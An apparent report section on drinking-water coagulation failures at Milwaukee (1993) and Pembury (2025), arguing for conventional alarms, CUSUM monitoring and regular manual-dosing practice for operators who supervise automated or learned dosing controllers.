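A plant needs fast alarms for large faults as well as slower checks for small ones. Taking a week to find a sensor error of a few hundredths of an NTU may be acceptable, but a stopped coagulant pump needs to be found much sooner.

Shutting down the plant is also risky, because customers then depend on stored water. If a reservoir holds enough water for 12 hours, the plant has 12 hours to resume supply before taps run dry.

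### Milwaukee, 1993

Two coagulation failures show how well ordinary monitoring works in practice. People set the doses at both plants, and neither had a learned controller.

Milwaukee's two plants switched from alum to polyaluminium chloride in September 1992 over concern that the more acidic water produced by alum would leach lead and copper from old pipes. According to the National Academies' *Global Issues in Water, Sanitation, and Health*, the turbidity of treated water at the southern plant stayed at or below 0.25 NTU in February and early March 1993, then reached 0.35 NTU on 18 March. From 23 March the daily maximum was at least 0.45 NTU, and it peaked at 1.7 NTU on 28 and 30 March although staff had adjusted the dose. They went back to alum on 2 April, but turbidity reached 1.5 NTU again on 5 April, and the plant closed on 9 April.

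By then *Cryptosporidium* had passed through the filters. Mac Kenzie and colleagues estimated in *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994) that 403,000 people had fallen ill. Corso and colleagues put the cost of medical care and lost work at $96.2 million in *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (2003).

The southern plant had instruments that could have helped. Haycock (2025), in *How the outbreak of disease changed the way we engineer water*, quotes the investigators' finding that the streaming current monitor was installed incorrectly, so staff weren't using it. The continuous turbidity monitors for filtered water weren't running either. Staff measured turbidity only every eight hours, as infrequently as the rules allowed, and the water met every state and federal standard then in force.

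Milwaukee later put a continuous monitor on each filter, with an automatic shutdown above 0.3 NTU. This would probably have stopped the filters on 18 March, three weeks before the plant closed, so an ordinary alarm might have prevented much of the outbreak, though perhaps not all of it. More people than expected had fallen ill before 23 March, which suggests that parasites got through before the main rise in turbidity.

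A turbidity alarm probably wouldn't have caught the outbreak around Las Vegas. Kramer, Herwaldt and colleagues report in *Surveillance for Waterborne-Disease Outbreaks* that it lasted about seven months. The treated water's turbidity had averaged below 0.1 NTU over the previous three years and didn't rise markedly before or during the outbreak, so a controller that held turbidity exactly on target would have given no warning. Investigators linked the illness to drinking water only after the outbreak had ended.

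### Tunbridge Wells, 2025

Pembury water treatment works, which supplies the Tunbridge Wells area in southern England, shut down automatically on 26 November 2025, as designed, after turbidity just before the disinfection tank stayed above 0.3 NTU for more than ten minutes. The Drinking Water Inspectorate (2026), the regulator for England and Wales, found no evidence that inadequately disinfected water had reached the public. But repeated shutdowns drained the storage reservoir, and up to 60,170 people lost their supply from 29 November.

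Turbidity after the plant's combined flotation and filtration units began rising on 9 November, and by about 19 November all four units were deteriorating. On 22 November, a very high turbidity alarm generated two work orders, but the regulator found no specific follow-up. By the morning of 25 November, turbidity from one unit had been above 1 NTU for about 36 hours, including about 20 hours above the sensor's 2 NTU maximum.

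Staff set the coagulant pump's rate by hand, and it didn't adjust to the flow through the plant, so the dose rose when the flow fell. With the pump at 11 litres an hour, the dose would be about 38 parts per million at a flow of 80 litres a second, and about 56 parts per million at 55 litres a second. Nobody had done the quarterly jar test due in October, although an enforcement notice required it.

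The coagulant injector also blocked repeatedly. A switch was supposed to shut the plant down if coagulant stopped flowing, but it detected only zero flow, and a little coagulant was probably still getting through. Staff found the first of these blockages because someone remembered an earlier one. On 29 November, when customers were already losing supply, staff stopped the plant for about 90 minutes to inspect the injector and found it clear. A coagulant flow alarm of the kind the Irish EPA recommends would probably have shown that without a shutdown.

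A shift detector monitoring the raw water probably would not have helped. The regulator found turbidity, pH, conductivity and alkalinity within their usual seasonal ranges. The water had cooled from about 12°C to 8.5°C, which makes coagulation harder, but the plant had no continuous thermometer at its inlet and had successfully treated water at similar temperatures before. The clearest evidence was downstream. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test on turbidity after the filtration units could have detected the slow rise and raised an alarm well before the first shutdown, though someone would still have had to act on it.

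Staff also changed the shutdown limit under pressure. They raised it from 0.3 to 0.6 NTU for ten minutes, lowered it to 0.4 and raised it again. On 3 December the company told customers to boil their water, which allowed it to run the plant with a limit of 3.8 NTU and restore supply. That may have been the best choice left, but it shows that people can change a fixed limit when the consequences of shutting down become too serious. A learned controller that causes frequent shutdowns would put staff under the same pressure.

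South East Water's account of the cause differs from the regulator's. Mitchell reports in *South East Water Pembury failure cost £30m* that the company's chief executive said a backup coagulant system costing about £20,000 would probably have prevented the outage. The regulator wants automated, flow-paced dosing and real-time monitoring at the plant. A 2015 design included automated dosing, but the company never installed it. Pembury is therefore a good argument for conventional automation and shows that manual dosing has serious risks too.

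### Taking over after long automatic control

The last safeguard is an operator who can set the dose by hand. Staff at Milwaukee lacked experience in adjusting the new coagulant when turbidity spiked, according to the National Academies. At Pembury, the first emergency jar tests took place two days after the first shutdown, partly because the process scientist was unavailable. The regulator found that the initial tests should have used much higher doses. Nobody tested different pH values until the chemical supplier began helping on 1 December, although the coagulant lowers the pH.

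These operators were already dosing by hand. Operators who had spent a year supervising software would have had less practice, and automation bias might also make them slow to take over. Handovers would be too rare to keep their skills up. Hwaseong's 25 employees work in four-person teams, according to A1-HRD. If six teams shared two handovers a year, each would take over about once every three years, probably when the water was most difficult to treat.

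Newton argues in *Building The Augmented Operator* that utilities should train staff to supervise automation and question a model's outputs. Operators also need practice at dosing. Each team could run the plant by hand for one shift a month, starting with a jar test, and rehearse storms on a simulator. The manual shifts would give up some of the savings from automation, but they would produce records of doses that operators chose independently, which engineers need to retrain the model.

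An operator taking over also needs to see the current dose, how it has changed and which alarm triggered the handover. At Pembury, the control screens didn't show the coagulant dose.
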